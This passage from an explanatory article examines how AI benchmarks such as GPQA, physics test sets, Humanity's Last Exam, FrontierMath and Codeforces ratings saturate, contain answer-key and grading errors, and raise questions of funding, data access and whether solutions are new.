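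His colleague Tom Adamczewski is less comfortable with this defence. In 2020, he would have expected models that could answer such questions to affect the economy far more than they had by the time they scored around 50%. He suspects that real work is complex in ways that are inherently hard to test. Burnham replies that people have always expected too much of benchmarks, and that the enormous investment in AI since then suggests the scores were a sign of something important.

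They disagree mostly about how far a reader may generalise. Even Burnham's narrow claim depends on the model not having trained on the questions, which outsiders can't verify for a test that has been public since 2023. New questions of the same type, written after a model was trained, would be a better check than another run on Diamond.

### Saturation across sixty benchmarks

GPQA is one of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, almost half of which showed high or very high saturation. They call a test saturated if it can no longer separate the best models and its top scores are close to the highest achievable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, because it might still separate better models.

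The top five models in Vals AI's September table score between 93.94% and 95.45%. For those scores, the researchers' saturation index is about 0.97, near its maximum of 1. If all 198 questions count in full, instead of the reduced number the researchers use, the index is 0.64, which they would class as moderate. The index measures only how closely the models are bunched, but scores around 95% also leave little room for improvement.

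Tests that experts had written or selected were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age. This suggests that GPQA's expensive method keeps a test useful for longer, but the crowdsourced tests were older on average, and the researchers warn that age may explain part of the difference. Consistent with this pattern, Burnham says that GPQA became saturated only in the winter of 2025, two years after its release, while some supposedly hard mathematics tests were saturated as soon as o1 appeared.

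Larger tests also did better on the index, partly because it counts a given gap between models as more meaningful when a test has more questions. Multiple-choice tests did no better or worse than open-answer tests.

Secrecy is still useful, even though private tests have been found to saturate much as public ones do. It can keep the answers out of training data, but if models really learn graduate chemistry, their scores will rise on a secret chemistry test too.

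### What could replace tests like GPQA

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated" and the design behind it obsolete. That design has four features: the tasks use only text, they take an expert a few hours at most, the answers are easy to mark, and human experts do better than models. The article proposes giving up at least one of them.

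The easiest option is to move away from text. Epoch AI's staff did this in one of the few hard tests whose answers anyone can check. They laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%. The staff had no firm human baseline, but informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

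Longer tasks could include a series of card games in which a player has to learn from one game to the next, or a large software project such as writing a compiler that matches the ones programmers already use. A program could still mark these tasks.

If the answers no longer have to be easy to mark, models could enter competitions where people already judge each other's work. Epoch AI suggests best-paper awards, law reviews and short-story contests. Specialists would then have to judge every new answer, a difficulty GPQA avoids by having them write one answer key in advance.

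The last option is to set tasks beyond any human expert. Nobody can then write an answer key, so answers must be checked another way. Some unsolved mathematics problems are suitable because a program can verify their solutions. Optimisation tasks, such as making software run as fast as possible, also qualify. A human record provides a comparison, but models can keep improving after they pass it.

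Epoch AI acknowledges that all this takes more time and money, which tends to make tests smaller. If a model solves half the tasks on a 50-task test, its score has a margin of error of about ±14 points, twice as wide as on Diamond's 198 questions. Such a test can still show that models can do something new, but it will rarely show which of two similar models is better.

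## Physics benchmarks marked again by physicists

As a model gets better at a subject, it loses more marks to errors in the answer key. In September 2026, a team of physicists, most of them at Yale, measured how large this loss had become in physics.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32.3% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, yet physicists who used such models in their own work reported that the models were very capable. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined six benchmarks to find out whether the models or the tests were at fault. They used only text-only questions with a definite final answer.

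Three of the benchmarks adapt existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics has advanced problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 questions from many academic subjects. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on the theory of condensed matter, such as solids and magnets. CritPt has 70 challenges from across physics, and Artificial Analysis publishes models' scores on it.

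### Three labels for a wrong mark

The auditors gave each case one of three labels:

- Model error: the question and the key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- Grader error: the question and the key are sound and the model's answer is right, but the marking program rejects it.
- Benchmark error: the question or the key is defective. The key may be wrong, or the question may leave out an assumption that a solver needs and can't infer.

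| Benchmark | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 8 | 4 | 86 | 98 |
| PHYBench | 3 | 40 | 13 | 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | 0 | 48 | 26 | 74 |
| UGPhysics | 1 | 3 | 18 | 22 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 2 | unknown | 30 | 32 |
| CritPt | 5 | unknown | 21 | 26 |
| All six | 19 | 95 | 194 | 308 |

The model was at fault in 19 of the 308 cases, the grader in 95 and the benchmark in 194. But these cases weren't all selected in the same way. On the first four benchmarks, every case is a question that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all its attempts. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the auditors checked questions whether or not the model had failed them, so a faulty question counts even if it didn't lower the model's score. The first four benchmarks alone give a cleaner figure, with the model at fault in 12 of 250 failed questions (4.8%).

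The model may have given more than 12 bad answers, because the auditors labelled a defective question a benchmark error however poor the model's physics was.

### Two errors in full

In one PHYBench question, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

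The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron. The top ball presses on each lower ball with a force N, at an angle to the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3). The vertical parts of these three forces carry the top ball's weight P, so 3N√(2/3) = P and N = P/√6. The horizontal part, N/√3 or P/(3√2), pushes each lower ball outwards. Two stretches of rope meet at each ball at an angle of 60° and together pull it inwards with a force of √3 T. Setting the two forces equal gives T = P/(3√6).

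GPT-5.6 Sol answered T = P/(3√6). The key has T = (√6/18)P, which is what you get by multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6. Both are about 0.136P. PHYBench's program gave the model zero. It uses Expression Edit Distance, which compares how two formulas are written and can fail to detect that they are equal.

A PRISM-Physics question about a diver had a similar outcome. The program marked the model's answer wrong, although all four parts agreed with the key apart from small differences such as x(t) where the key had x. The reviewer wrote, "The two responses are identical."

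PHYBench and PRISM-Physics grade with rule-based programs, which account for 88 of the 95 grader errors. HLE uses an LLM judge that sees the answer key, and the auditors found only four grader errors there. But a better judge can't correct a wrong answer key, because HLE's instructions tell the judge not to solve the problem or argue for any answer but the key's.

The second example is challenge 44 of CritPt, a defective question about the Kitaev honeycomb model. In this model, quantum spins sit at the corners of a honeycomb grid and each interacts with three neighbours. The question sets the three interaction strengths, Jx, Jy and Jz, to 1 on a small grid whose edges wrap around. It asks how many states share the lowest energy, how many of those states belong to a class called flux-free, and what the lowest energy is to three decimal places.

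The question never writes out the formula for the energy, and physicists use two versions. Some multiply J by pairs of Pauli matrices, σ, and others by pairs of spin operators, S = σ/2. Every term contains two of these, so the second version makes each term, and therefore the total energy, a quarter as large. Someone who finds an energy of −4 with the first version would find −1 with the second. The numbers of states come out the same either way, but a solver can match the key's energy only by guessing which version its writer had in mind. The auditor added the missing formula:

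H = −Σσᵢˣσⱼˣ − Σσᵢʸσⱼʸ − Σσᵢᶻσⱼᶻ

Each sum runs over the links in one of the grid's three directions. The calculation is as hard as before, but it now has a single answer.

Some faults are much simpler. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars. A cosine is never greater than 1, so this ratio can't be negative, but the answer key gave −√2. The question's writer derived the right formula but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 − √2, which is correct.

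### Scores before and after correction

On the first four benchmarks, the team dropped the questions the auditors found faulty. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the auditors repaired the faulty questions where they could and dropped those they couldn't repair. The models then answered the remaining questions again, and an LLM judge with the corrected key marked the answers in the same way on all six benchmarks.

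| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions kept | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

All the scores are mean@4, except the first CritPt score, which is a mean@5 from Artificial Analysis.

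The correction also changed how the models compared. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 46.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. Afterwards all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6 Sol first. A large part of the original gap probably reflected differences in how the models wrote their formulas. The new order means little, because the leaders are 0.3 points apart and the team had dropped only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed.

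### How well the audit holds up

Removing questions that a model failed raises its score even if no more of its answers are found to be correct. This could explain the whole increase on HLE-Physics. GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored 47.3%, equivalent to 95.5 correct answers out of 202. The auditors removed 86 questions that it had failed in every attempt of a separate run. If it had scored zero on those 86, the same 95.5 answers would give it 82.3% on the remaining 116, more than the 78.7% it actually scored. The result therefore depends on whether the auditors were right to remove those 86 questions.

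They also never checked the 104 questions that the model had passed. On some of those, the model may have given the same wrong answer as the answer key. If this happened on 20 questions, excluding them would lower its corrected score from 78.7% to 74.2%. This bias is probably not large enough to overturn the finding.

Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after they dropped questions cover different questions. They say they weren't simply removing questions the model couldn't do, because in many cases the model had solved a dropped question correctly and the answer key was wrong. They don't say how many.

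CMT-Benchmark is mostly free of this problem. The auditors checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the same judge marked the answers before and after. The rise from 61.0% to 87.2% is therefore the study's clearest evidence that faulty materials had lowered a score. But the result relies on one expert per question, who decided the new wording and the new answer key. The experts could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves.

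Physics PhD students reviewed the other four audited sets that contributed to the 250 failures. They saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, and either could have biased them in the model's favour. Two students reviewed each of 196 questions and chose different labels for 56. In 34 of these disputes, one student attributed the failure to the grader and the other to the benchmark. In the remaining 22, one student attributed it to the model. A third review settled every dispute. If it had attributed all 22 to the model, the model's errors would have risen from 12 to at most 34 of the 250, or 14%.

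So the disputes alone can't overturn the result. But two students who have read the same AI review may agree because of it, and a comparison with students who hadn't seen the review would have shown how much it affected their agreement.

CritPt's official answers are secret and its marking service reports only a total score, so specialists solved the questions themselves and used their own answers as the key. The team lacked experts for some subfields and covered only 56 of the 70 challenges. The specialists found 21 of these faulty, repaired 19 and dropped two. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed the 14 challenges not covered and the two dropped, its score would have been 67.5%, twice the official figure.

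The repairs explain little of the gap, because the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges in their original wording. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of it to marking, as on PHYBench. That is plausible, but the official key could be wrong, or the specialists could have made the same mistakes as the model. Software tools may also have helped GPT-5.6 Sol in the audit, but they can't explain the whole gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had none and still went from 17.7% to 54.6%. Only the people who hold the official key can determine which explanation is right.

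Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a section on the company's own corrected version of CritPt. According to Ansari and colleagues, Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements, and its model then scored 88.4%. This supports the view that the official scores are too low, although Anthropic benefits from a high score and used a different judge and a different set of questions.

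The models also made real mistakes. On 45 of the 462 questions that the team kept, GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. In every attempt at one question, about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points. The rule holds only for positions at a single moment, and the fragments can land at different times. On another question, the model used a wavelength that the question excluded.

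A score near 90% on such questions does not mean that a model can do research. The team also tested GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

### How a hard exam collects faulty questions

HLE-Physics had the most faulty questions of the six benchmarks, and the exam's rule for choosing questions helps explain why. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, describes how the exam was built. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions and competed for prizes of up to $5,000 each. Several models tried every question before a person reviewed it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if all the models failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model succeeded.

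A question with a wrong key passes this filter almost automatically, because a model that solves it will disagree with the key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. All 50 faulty questions go forward, but only 190 of the sound ones do. The share of faulty questions has risen from 5% to 21%. In general, a share f becomes

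f / (f + (1 − f)q)

where q is the share of sound questions that the models fail. Better models make q smaller, so the same rule lets through a larger proportion of faulty questions.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to get a question past the models, and about 13,000 (19%) succeeded. If each attempt had been a separate question and every faulty one had got through, the filter would have multiplied the share of faulty questions by about five. The true factor is uncertain because contributors may have submitted several versions of a question.

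Human reviewers could have removed these questions afterwards. They had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full. After the exam's release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors.

The Yale audit applied a similar filter a second time. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve most of the sound questions, so those it failed in every attempt were mostly faulty. As a result, 86 of its 98 failures on HLE-Physics (88%) were benchmark errors, but those 86 make up 43% of all 202 questions.

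### Other audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Doubts about the exam were more than a year old by then. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent and independent experts, and found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the verdict on the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule for selecting questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

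The exam's organisers gave lower figures. They had recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. A review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts for each, found disagreement of about 18%. Counting every question that at least one expert disputed raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. The organisers argued that a single reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that proves an answer right.

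They also objected to using the literature as the standard, because some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a search may not find, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These objections to FutureHouse's count are reasonable, but if an answer rests on one contributor's unpublished experience, outsiders can't confirm it either. The organisers promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, to correct errors and add new questions.

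*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions, accepting 668 as published, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The number of revisions overstates the effect on scores, because some changed only the worked solution, which scoring ignores. After the revisions, models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on questions with a corrected statement or answer, where GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%.

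The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they tested two of them. They also used models to flag doubtful questions and suggest fixes, so the new answer key may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, as they did at Yale.

The two audits differed greatly in physics. Zhai and colleagues judged only 30% of the problem statements valid among the physics questions they did not accept as published, and they marked most of the others uncertain. For the same group of questions in mathematics, and in biology and medicine, they judged more than 92% valid. The Yale auditors gave a definite label to every physics question they reviewed. They may have had the expertise to settle questions that Alibaba's reviewers could not, or been quicker to call an incomplete question faulty. Both teams have published their data, so a physicist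 could compare their verdicts question by question.

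## FrontierMath: a private mathematics test

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a mathematics test, in November 2024. Unlike GPQA, the test is almost entirely secret, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of its problems as samples.

According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), more than 70 mathematicians wrote original problems for the test. Experts vetted the problems. The first 300 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems.

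Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, often a whole number. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model can reason at length and run code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is right and none if it is wrong.

Such answers can be very hard to guess. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 281,718,171,540 as the answer to one public problem as first printed. But as with GPQA, a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. A model that spots a pattern in a few small cases can get full marks without being able to prove that the pattern continues.

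### OpenAI's money and access

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and said that it had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

In January 2025, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong. AiNews quoted the contractor as saying that people should know before they agree to contribute that their work might help make AI more capable. It also reported that six contributors had told Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, that nobody had informed them of OpenAI's access.

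Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described each company's rights to the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. For that set, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

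Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before the November launch but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. But the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open with them.

Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that a hold-out set "unseen-by-OpenAI" allowed independent checks. He overstated that second safeguard, since the set was unfinished and OpenAI was going to see its questions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that he believed the o3 score but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

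OpenAI had not yet told Fortune whether it used the problems when training o3. According to *Thinking Machines*, both organisations issued clarifications that stressed the verbal agreement.

Even if a developer keeps a promise not to train on the problems, having the answers lets it score every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score, much as Meta could keep the best of its 27 variants on the Arena. This fits the model to the test even though the model never sees an answer. I know of no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders can't rule it out.

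A held-out set offers a partial test. If a developer has fitted its model to the problems it holds, the model should do worse on the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026:

| Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

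The first row fits the suspicion, but the second shows a gap in the opposite direction. Epoch AI found neither gap statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about ±15 points, so the data fit anything from no advantage to one of 25 points. In Tier 4, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the rest. Testing a model from a rival developer, which has none of the solutions, on the same split would help to show whether they are.

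### Checks that only the owner can make

Unlike the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, most FrontierMath questions are private, so mathematicians can't look up one they doubt. Epoch AI therefore has to find the faulty questions and wrong answers itself. It also has to make sure the marking program accepts correct answers, test every model under comparable conditions, and publish results its funders may dislike.

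Epoch AI also has to keep the questions private, although testing a closed model usually means sending them to the developer's servers. It tested DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, on servers run by a company other than the developer, for data security. When it tested a Google research system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), its staff typed in the problems themselves, and the developers could not watch the system work.

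Some of the companies whose models Epoch AI tests also pay it. Google commissioned Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, and xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4. Epoch AI says it kept editorial control both times. It gave Grok 4 a score of 2% on Tier 4, which suggests that xAI's payment did not secure a favorable result. Network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 questions.

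### The errors in the test

In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The marking program for one had rejected correct answers from five versions or settings of OpenAI's models, and the question in the other was wrong.

Four months later, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then went through the test, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI had repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Two are public, and the other 41 count towards scores.

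Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. The old scores were therefore a fair guide to which model was better, but they understated what the models could do.

As in physics, the best models lost the most points. If 40% of the problems are faulty, and models get no credit for faulty problems they would otherwise have solved, a model able to solve 5% of the problems loses 2 percentage points and one able to solve 90% loses 36. Correcting an old score requires retesting the model rather than just adding points back, because it might have failed the repaired problems too.

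Some of these faults may have been in the test since its launch 19 months earlier. Epoch AI found them and published how many there were, but until then readers had no way to tell that a low score might be due to errors in the test.

### From 5% to 97.6%

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI rounds Astra's score to 98%. The table gives some of the scores in between, and most of its counts were calculated from the percentages.

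| Date | System | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | 2 or 3 of 48 | about 5% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| June 2026, corrected test | Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 41 | 88% |
| September 2026, corrected test | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

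The first and last figures are not strictly comparable because both the questions and the test conditions changed in between. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text they read and write) because the models kept running out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that staff tested GPT-5 Pro by hand in its web app, with web search switched on. Google's system had no limit on tokens or model calls.

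Even so, most of the rise is real. Of the 41 problems that now count, Epoch AI repaired at most 12 in June and two in January, so at least 27 have not changed since the launch. Astra failed one problem overall, so it solved at least 26 of those 27, while the best model of July 2025 solved at most three. The score on identical questions therefore rose from at most 11% to at least 96%, although larger budgets probably account for part of that.

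OpenAI's access can't explain the high scores either. Anthropic has none of the solutions, and its Claude Fable 5 still solved 88% of the problems.

### Problems that nobody has solved

With Tier 4 saturated, a test of the same kind would need harder problems, which mathematicians would have to solve first. Using unsolved problems removes that step and means there is no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes, but someone still has to check the solutions.

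Epoch AI has a separate test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, made up of unsolved problems whose solutions are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Each problem has its own checking program. OpenAI is the only company that has bought access to these programs, but Epoch AI owns this test. A mathematician must also confirm a solution before it counts in the headline results, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

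Most open problems don't fit this format. The Erdős–Straus conjecture is that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. For n = 5, one solution is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20, which anyone can check. But establishing the claim for every n takes a proof, because no list of examples can cover them all.

That conjecture is one of 68 in a test that Epoch AI introduced in September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). All 68 come from the work of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed or popularised more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, chose the 68 from 652 unsolved ones as the hardest and most interesting. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

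Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It gets no human help or internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain the rule by citing the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes and not its failures. If a company announces ten solutions, a reader can't tell whether it tried 20 problems or 2,000.

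GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but went over budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured its spending at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts meant to stop at $300 had cost up to $572. Epoch AI recalculated the costs and threw out the third solution, which had cost $405. Astra had paced its work using a display that overstated its remaining budget, so it might have done better with the correct figure.

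The discarded solution was to Problem 1, which dates from 1931. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 have 16 subsets, counting the empty one, and no two subsets have the same sum. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, and Erdős conjectured that if all the sums differ, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In this example, the largest number is 7/16 of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, with enough numbers, the largest can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like.

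Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all of them, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, including Problem 1. The total cost was more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. About 200 attempts produced 14 solutions, ten of them to the same two problems, which Astra solved every time. Success depended much more on the problem than on luck, so the formula for independent attempts would be misleading here.

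The 3% figure may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model has to both find a proof and write it in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points in the plane. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a known theorem that Lean's library lacked.

By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Seventeen is 25% of the set, but that figure combines everyone's successes on any budget and leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be compared with Astra's 3%.

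### Whether a solution is new

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not whether someone had already found it. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

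Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot quotes him as explaining that "open" on his website means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and so did Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher. Bubeck said people had misunderstood him, but Marcus did not believe this explanation.

The mathematics in those papers could have been sound, in which case a check for correctness would have passed all ten solutions. The mistake was to treat one man's list as a complete record of what mathematicians had proved.

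Finding lost papers is useful in itself, and it was a large part of what AI could do with the list. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

A model can also write out an existing proof without citing it. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. The model may have worked out the proof itself or picked it up in training, and the proof alone would not show which. Ten days later the pair had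 a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

Even when a question is private, a model can find published work that helps answer it. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems. According to longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint that spared it much of the work.

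A literature search can find an earlier version of a result, but it can't fully prove that none exists. The evidence that a result is new is stronger when many specialists have studied the problem. Solutions to Bloom's 68 problems are therefore more likely to be new than solutions to the rest of his list, because mathematicians have studied most of the 68 for decades and would probably know of an earlier solution. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to distinguish this from a significant new idea.

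## Competitive programming: contests marked by machine

A programming contest has to keep its problems secret only until it starts, because the next contest will use new ones, whereas FrontierMath's questions have to stay secret for years. A program called an online judge marks the entries, so nobody has to read a contestant's code to decide whether it works.

### How an online judge works

A contest problem describes the input a program will receive and the output it must print, and sets limits on running time and memory. A contestant submits source code. An automated judge compiles it, runs it on hidden inputs and checks each output. In most contests, a program must pass every test to be marked "Accepted". Otherwise the contestant gets a short verdict such as "Wrong Answer" or "Time Limit Exceeded".

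A correct program can still fail if it exceeds the time limit. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem with two strings of zeros and ones, each up to a million digits long. The task is to find the fewest digits that have to change for the shorter string to appear inside the longer one. The obvious program slides the shorter string along the longer one and counts the mismatches at each position. For strings of a million and half a million digits, that takes about 250 billion comparisons, and the time limit is three seconds. A contestant needs to know the fast Fourier transform, which produces all the counts in one pass.

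A wrong program can also pass if the tests are weak. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number of coins that make up a given amount, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A contestant writes a program that always takes the largest coin that still fits. It correctly takes 4 and 1 for 5, but for 6 it takes 4, 1 and 1 instead of two 3s. Among the amounts from 1 to 9, only 6 exposes the mistake, so a judge that tests only 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 will accept the program, which is a false positive.

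Codeforces, a leading contest site, has people look for such gaps before and during a contest. Its testers, typically from the top 1% of contestants, write awkward inputs until the tests catch every flawed program they can think of. During the contest, contestants can "hack" each other by submitting an input that breaks someone else's program, and the site adds each successful hack to the final tests. The automatic judge can mark programs without an expert because experts have already helped write the tests, as they wrote GPQA's answer key.

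### What goes into a Codeforces rating

Codeforces gives each contestant a rating. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one contestant will finish above the other, using the same formula as Chatbot Arena. Contestants gain points when they place higher than predicted and lose points when they place lower. Problems also have ratings, and a contestant rated 1700 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 1700 during the contest.

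OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gave its o3 model a rating of 2724, above 99.8% of active contestants. This was OpenAI's own estimate, not a rating earned in live contests. The company simulated 12 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, after o3's training data ended. It ran the full tests on its own copy of the judge, and submitted solutions to the hardest problems to the real site to make sure the verdicts matched. It then worked out where o3 would have placed in each contest and which rating best fit those places.

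For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs. A scoring model ranked them, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of ten submissions passed. On one problem rated 1700, only nine of the 1,162 programs were correct, less than 1%. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 8% of the time, but with the ranking, o3 solved the problem on its fourth submission.

OpenAI also had to decide what solving times to give o3, because Codeforces gives more points for quick solutions. It used the median time of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. This gave o3 a lower rating than its real times would have if it had run on a very large cluster of computers.

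Choices like these can change a result substantially, as OpenAI found with an earlier system, o1-ioi. OpenAI had tuned it for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. In 2024, with the organisers' permission, it worked on the problems live under the contestants' rules. It wrote 10,000 programs for each problem, ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted the most promising. The table adds results for o4-mini from Zheng and colleagues.

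| System | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi on Codeforces | No selection | 1807 |
| o1-ioi on Codeforces | Drops programs that fail the public examples | 2092 |
| o1-ioi on Codeforces | Full selection method | 2214 |
| o1-ioi at the 2024 IOI | 50 random submissions per problem | 156 points |
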